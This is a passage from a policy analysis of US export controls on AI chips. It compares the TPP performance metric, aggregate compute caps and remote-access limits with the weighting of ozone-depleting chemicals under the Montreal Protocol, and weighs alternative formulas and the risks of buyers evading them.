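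The gap between the chips depends heavily on what is measured. The B300 gets its high TPP from 4-bit arithmetic, which the Institute for Progress said in December 2025 was not yet known to have been useful for training leading models. In 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 is about 17 times as fast as the H20 and 2.5 times as fast as the H200. Its memory bandwidth is only 2 times that of the H20 and 1.7 times that of the H200. The relaxed policy therefore greatly increased how fast Chinese companies could legally train models, but only slightly increased how fast a single chip could generate text.

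A gap in chip performance can also be expressed as a delay. If both countries used the same number of chips and the computing needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a buyer limited to the H20 would reach that capability about 21 months after a buyer with the B300. With the H200, the delay would be about nine months. These figures are at least as uncertain as the sixfold estimate, but they suggest that chip controls delay buyers by months or a few years.

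China can also buy chips from Huawei. According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which implies a TPP of roughly 12,000 for the Huawei chip. The B300 was therefore about five times as fast as the best chip available in China in 2025, not 23.6 times. Huawei struggles to make enough chips, however. The Institute for Progress expected China's AI chip production that year to be only 1–4% of US production, measured by computing power.

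The harm that chip sales could do depends partly on how many are sold, but the H200's TPP is the same at any sales volume. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the relaxed policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. The Institute for Progress projected that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China that year. Unlimited H200 sales could cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Nvidia's decision to stop shipments in November makes the larger sales figures unlikely for 2026.

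### The case for TPP

An exporter can usually calculate TPP from a specification sheet before a sale, and BIS can check the calculation. A speed test on a language model would better predict a chip's usefulness on the day of the test, but the result would depend on the software. A seller could supply slow software for the test, and the buyer could install something faster later. TPP is based on the chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed, which no later software can exceed.

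A threshold also needs only a rough ranking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still workable. Its evidence is that the October 2023 rule appears to have covered the relevant chips, after which smuggling replaced lawful workarounds. The H20 is a large exception, since Nvidia sold it legally in great numbers. But the smuggling supports part of the argument, because buyers would not pay extra and risk prosecution for chips above the threshold if lawful chips served them equally well.

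If BIS's rules cover a harmless Xeon, the exporter sends a notice and waits 25 days, but if they miss a useful AI chip, nobody reviews the sale. This gives a regulator reason to set thresholds low and approve harmless exports quickly, provided it has enough staff and customers do not turn to other suppliers while they wait.

Convenience is still a poor reason to trust a number. CSIS favours computing power as the main unit of competition, but it warns against "legibility theater", in which analysts measure whatever is easiest to count. This is a weaker objection to using TPP to decide which sales to examine than to using it to decide how dangerous those sales are.

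### TPP on the four properties

TPP ranks chips of different generations correctly for most purposes, because arithmetic and memory have improved together. From the V100 to the H100, TPP rose almost eightfold and memory bandwidth almost fourfold. The ranking is least reliable near a threshold, where companies design chips to maximize performance that the formula doesn't count.

A chip's TPP is not proportional to the harm it could do. The B300's TPP is 3.54 times the H200's, but training a model with 3.54 times as many operations would add about 0.21 to its capability on Ho and colleagues' scale, or a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This matters less for a threshold on single chips than for a total across chips. Adding up TPP across chips is also unreliable because TPP leaves out the links between them.

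TPP's greatest weakness as a measure of harm is that its relation to harm changes quickly. Estimates of halon-1301's ODP ranged from 12 to 17 over more than two decades, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability may fall sixfold in one year. If the danger is a particular capability, BIS has reason to lower the thresholds over time. But at the MIT researchers' rate of improvement, the ratio of the best American chips' performance to a fixed threshold also grows about sevenfold over four years, so officials who care only about keeping the American lead could raise the threshold.

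## Whether computing power can be weighted and added up like ozone-depleting chemicals

A threshold on single chips doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can collect. Regulators can limit the total by adding up TPP across chips, but the scores then determine how many of one chip count as equal to another, as ODP does for chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. US officials were adding up computing power for export controls long before anyone sold AI chips, and their formulas addressed some of the same problems.

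### Composite theoretical performance and its successor

From 1993, US rules rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters scored each processor and then combined the scores:

CTP = TP<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>TP<sub>2</sub> + … + C<sub>n</sub>TP<sub>n</sub>

TP is the score of one processor, and C is the fraction of that score that counts for each processor after the first. For processors with separate memories, C started at 0.75 and fell in steps to 0.30 beyond the 256th processor. It fell further if the data channels to a processor carried less than 20 megabytes per second. A machine with 256 identical processors therefore scored about 130 times as much as one processor if its channels met that threshold, and about 65 times as much if they carried 10 megabytes per second.

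CTP allowed for the fact that linked processors rarely deliver the sum of their separate speeds, but its constants went out of date. By the early 2000s an ordinary office network could carry about 125 megabytes per second, so the penalty for slow links no longer applied. Ordinary processors also kept reaching the limits, and officials kept raising the limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised one limit to 33,000, citing continuing advances in the industry. A separate revision raised another from 28,000 to 190,000. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2000 that the measure was outdated, partly because buyers could link weaker machines into a stronger one.

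In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate export controls, agreed on a simpler formula called adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States adopted it four months later through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), written by an advisory committee, describes both the old and new formulas as ways to rate computers for export control. To calculate APP, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate of 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others.

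Vector machines of the period came closer to their peak speed on scientific problems, largely because they had faster memory, and the higher weight roughly allowed for that. But to qualify for it, a processor needed vector registers (small stores inside the processor) that held at least 64 numbers each. A processor whose registers held 32 numbers would have counted at a third of the weight.

APP has no discount for large numbers of processors. Instead, exporters add up processors only if the processors share memory or specially designed hardware connects them, so a room of separate servers on an ordinary network does not count as one computer. The formula has lasted longer than CTP did, although its limits have gone up too. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* quotes a US rule that raised the APP level after a Wassenaar meeting in 2009.

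### National allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to a Montreal-style cap on computing power in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and areas. It kept the strict existing policy for China and other arms-embargoed countries.

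Every other country would have received an allocation of 790 million aggregate TPP for 2025 to 2027, the sum of each chip's TPP, equal to about 49,900 H100s. BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its allocation and refused them afterwards. India and Iceland would have received the same allocation, whereas the Montreal Protocol bases each country's limit on its past use. BIS could have doubled the allocation for governments that promised to protect the chips.

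Companies that met security standards could have applied for a larger, separate allocation in each country. It started at 633,000,000 TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to 5,064,000,000 TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep such companies about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. It did not give a similar explanation of how it set its limits on single chips.

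A smaller exception allowed each buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS considered this far too little to train the most advanced models. But chips bought under the exception did not count towards the national allocation, so thirty separate buyers in one country could together have imported 807,000,000 TPP in a year, more than the country's three-year allocation. How dangerous this would have been depended on whether the buyers could link their chips, which the TPP total did not measure.

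The rule also combined a weighted total with a threshold. It counted only chips in 3A090.a, the more tightly controlled category, so an H20 added nothing to the total. Similarly, an ozone-depleting chemical not listed in the treaty's annexes counts as zero.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from companies and allied governments. It never did, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

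### The limit on remote access

The rule that rescinded those allocations introduced a different total. BIS had held since a 2009 opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in another country even if shipping those chips to the company would have required a licence.

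Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after it receives the chips. Data centres that were already serving them before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

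Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. It takes only three of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks, which are cabinets of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. Each chip has a TPP of 60,000, for a total of 4,320,000 per rack. For its still newer Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia gives a 4-bit rate of 3.6 million trillion operations per second for inference, which implies a TPP of 14,400,000, and 2.5 million trillion for training, which implies 10,000,000. One rack may therefore be above or below the limit, depending on whether the inference rate relies on sparsity, which exporters must ignore when calculating TPP.

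A customer just below the limit still has a useful amount of computing power. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million H800-hours. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed, so 757 of them could train V3 in about five months. But a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them more than ten years at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate.

BIS counts linked data centres as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Otherwise, an operator could stay under the limit by dividing 3,000 H200s among four buildings and joining them with optical fibre. To have the sites counted separately, the operator has to leave them unlinked, which makes them less useful for training one large model. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing power they sell to these customers from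 the rest. Separation could reduce risk, or it could just be a way around the limit, since a customer who wants to run many copies of a finished model has little need for linked sites.

The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, which BIS does not consider the same threat to national security, resembles the treaty's exemption for methyl bromide, since in both cases an item's use determines whether it counts. But methyl bromide can be used only once, while an H200 running a recommender system can be switched to training a language model the same day. If that switch takes the customer above the limit without a licence, the customer has breached the rule rather than gamed it, but an inspector would have to see what the chips were running to detect the breach.

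### The H100 as a reference unit

Researchers have an informal equivalent of the ODP tonne. Epoch AI, which estimates how many AI chips the world has, converts different chip models into "H100-equivalents", usually based on their peak arithmetic rates. The H100 has a value of 1, as CFC-11 does on the ODP scale. The figures below compare each chip with an H100 on three measures, using manufacturers' specifications.

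| Chip | TPP | 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| MI325X | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.79 |
| B300 | 3.54 | 2.5 | 2.39 |

Under a cap on aggregate TPP, a buyer who gives up one B300 can get 3.54 H200s, which together have more than twice the B300's memory bandwidth and can therefore generate text for users much faster. If H20s counted toward the cap, the buyer could get almost 24 of them, with about twelve times the B300's memory bandwidth. Replacing CFC-114 with CFC-113 at the treaty's rates produces a smaller error, almost doubling the damage.

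The two reference units also serve different purposes. ODP divides a chemical's estimated harm to the ozone layer by the estimate for CFC-11, which cancels some of the errors in both estimates. Dividing a chip's arithmetic rate by the H100's only makes a large number easier to picture, because the rate isn't an estimate of harm and has no such errors to cancel.

H100-equivalents can remain useful as algorithms improve, because better algorithms generally make all chips more productive without necessarily changing how a B300 compares with an H100. The comparison shifts when a technique suits only some chips. If developers learn to train leading models in 4-bit arithmetic, a B300 could perform about 14,000 trillion operations per second, while an H100, which has no 4-bit circuits, would run at its 8-bit rate of 1,979 trillion. In arithmetic speed, a B300 would then be worth about seven H100s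 for training instead of 2.5, but the ratio of their TPPs would still be 3.54.

A tonne of CFC-11 does a fixed amount of damage, but TPP is a rate, so the work a chip does also depends on how long it runs. A company that rents 757 H200s for a year gets about 9,100 chip-months and stays below the November limit. One that rents 1,500 for a month exceeds the limit, though it gets only a sixth as much computing. The Diffusion Rule's allocations counted installed chips and removed those that had failed, so they also limited how fast a country could compute but not for how long. To limit total computing, a regulator would have to multiply TPP by hours of use, which customs officers can't measure.

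### Linked and scattered chips

Ten thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 158,320,000 wherever they are. They can train a large model if they are in one building with fast links, but not by ordinary methods if they are spread across ten thousand offices, because the chips need to exchange results after every step of training.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, a full set of adjustments at 16 bits each is 140 gigabytes. Sending it once takes about 3 seconds over a data-centre link of 50 gigabytes per second and about 19 minutes over an office connection of 1 gigabit per second. In a run with 100,000 steps, these transfers would take about three days in the data centre and about three and a half years in the offices, even if each office sent the adjustments only once per step.

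CFCs mix through the atmosphere, so ten thousand leaking refrigerators in ten thousand towns destroy almost exactly as much ozone as one factory that leaks the same total amount. Interactions between chlorine and bromine make the weighted sum inexact, but they don't depend on who released the gas or how the sources are connected.

The sum of processors' peak rates can be a poor measure of how fast a real machine runs. TOP500 (2007) ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations, a test called LINPACK. Two clusters on its June list both achieved 4.38 trillion operations per second. One, at Los Alamos, used a fast network called InfiniBand and had a combined peak of 5.07 trillion. The other, at Cold Spring Harbor, used ordinary gigabit Ethernet and had a combined peak of 8.06 trillion. Yet two other clusters near them on the list, one with each type of network, both reached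 about 65% of their peak. The type of network alone is therefore not a reliable guide to how much to reduce the summed peak. LINPACK also exchanges data differently from AI training.

Software can also make scattered chips more useful. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. In tests on small models, it cut communication about 500-fold. The same reduction would shorten the three and a half years in the example to less than three days. If such methods work as well for the largest models, it will matter less whether data centres are linked, and a simple sum of TPP will be more accurate for training.

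For inference, the computing power of scattered chips already adds up fairly well, as long as each site can hold the whole model. Two sites that each run a thousand copies of a program that looks for security flaws do about as much as one site running two thousand. So whether TPP is additive depends on how the buyer uses the chips.

Aggregate TPP also doesn't reflect how ownership of the chips is divided. It is the same whether one company has 10,000 chips or ten companies have 1,000 each. If they all train for the same time, the relation that Ho and colleagues measured between training compute and capability implies that the one company's model will be more capable than each of the others, by over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A regulator who fears the single most capable model should worry more about the one company, while a regulator who fears widespread misuse may worry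 more about the ten.

### Could regulators build a better total?

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators kept halons apart from CFCs partly because they distrusted the weights used to compare them. BIS could put training chips and inference chips in separate groups with separate limits, which would stop a buyer from trading one B300 for many memory-heavy chips. The main objection is that the same chip can do both jobs. An H200 is good at both, and reinforcement learning combines them in one training run. CFC-12 can't become a halon, but owners could change a chip's use with software, and manufacturers would design chips to fall into whichever group had more room under its limit.

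A regulator could avoid sorting chips by counting each one toward two totals. Suppose a data centre were limited to 12,000,000 TPP and to the memory bandwidth of 758 H200s, about 3.64 million gigabytes per second. If H20s counted toward both limits, the first would allow 5,067 of them and the second only about 910. But the two limits would not cover other features, such as the speed of links between chips, and buyers would look for products that were strong in those.

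Another option is a single weight that includes memory bandwidth. One version takes a chip's TPP and memory bandwidth relative to the H100, multiplies them and takes the square root:

weight = √(relative TPP × relative memory bandwidth)

Weighting chips by the square root of TPP times bandwidth, each relative to the H100, would raise the H20's weight from 0.15 to 0.42 and lower the B300's from 3.54 to 2.91. The square root keeps manufacturers from reducing the total weight by splitting a chip into equal parts. If an H100 were split into four equal chips, each would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the bandwidth. Each would have a weight of 1/4, for a total of 1. Without the square root, each would have a weight of 1/16, for a total of 1/4.

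Nobody can derive the right balance between arithmetic and memory in such a formula from physics. Weighting them equally is a guess, and the right balance differs between training and inference. The definitions would also create loopholes. In its January 2026 licensing policy, BIS counts only bandwidth to DRAM, the usual type of memory in accelerators. The American company Groq makes an inference chip that uses no DRAM and holds the model's parameters in memory on the processor die. Under that definition, the formula would give the chip a weight of zero, even though it generates text very quickly.

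Adding interconnect bandwidth to the weight would again reward chipmakers for cutting bandwidth, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, although a smooth weight would at least remove the large reward for going just below a cutoff. The weight would also measure how well a chip could be linked to others, not whether its owner had linked it. A fixed allowance for links can also go out of date quickly, as it did in CTP. The combined metrics that Ning and Wentzlaff tested would leave chipmakers less to gain from redesign, but the tests compared the metrics with the speed of individual designs and did not use them as weights in a total.

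Regulators could instead measure performance directly. A benchmark run on a whole cluster would include the effects of memory, links and software, as LINPACK did for the two clusters with equal results. But exporters need a licence before the cluster exists to be tested. Sellers would also have a reason to make their products look slow, which software can do temporarily. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ether, so that more of them would go to gamers. Nvidia soon accidentally released a driver without the limit, and by the following year miners could remove the limit completely. A chip exporter could deliberately use a similar limit to get a low score, then have it removed after the sale.

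Any of these weights would need revision. The Protocol's scientific panel, which reviews the evidence about every four years, offers a model, but that schedule is too slow for AI. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls about 1,300-fold in four years. More frequent revision is possible, since the Diffusion Rule provided for annual reviews by four government departments and set its company allocations by quarter.

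The main objection to scheduled revision is that experts can't decide what the number is for. The Protocol's scientists estimate a physical quantity, and the parties already agree that less ozone loss is better. A panel on chips would first have to know whether BIS wanted to preserve an American lead or keep a dangerous capability out of reach, because the two aims can call for opposite changes to the limit. The revisions to the older computer controls described above all raised the limit.

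With a timetable, buyers would also know when to stockpile. New weights could change the status of data centres whose equipment had not changed. An operator using 200 B300s to serve Chinese customers has about 11.2 million TPP and needs no licence. If experts raised the B300's weight by 10%, the same chips would exceed the 12 million threshold. BIS would then have to require a licence for equipment already in use or exempt it, and an exemption would give buyers a reason to install as many chips as possible before each review.
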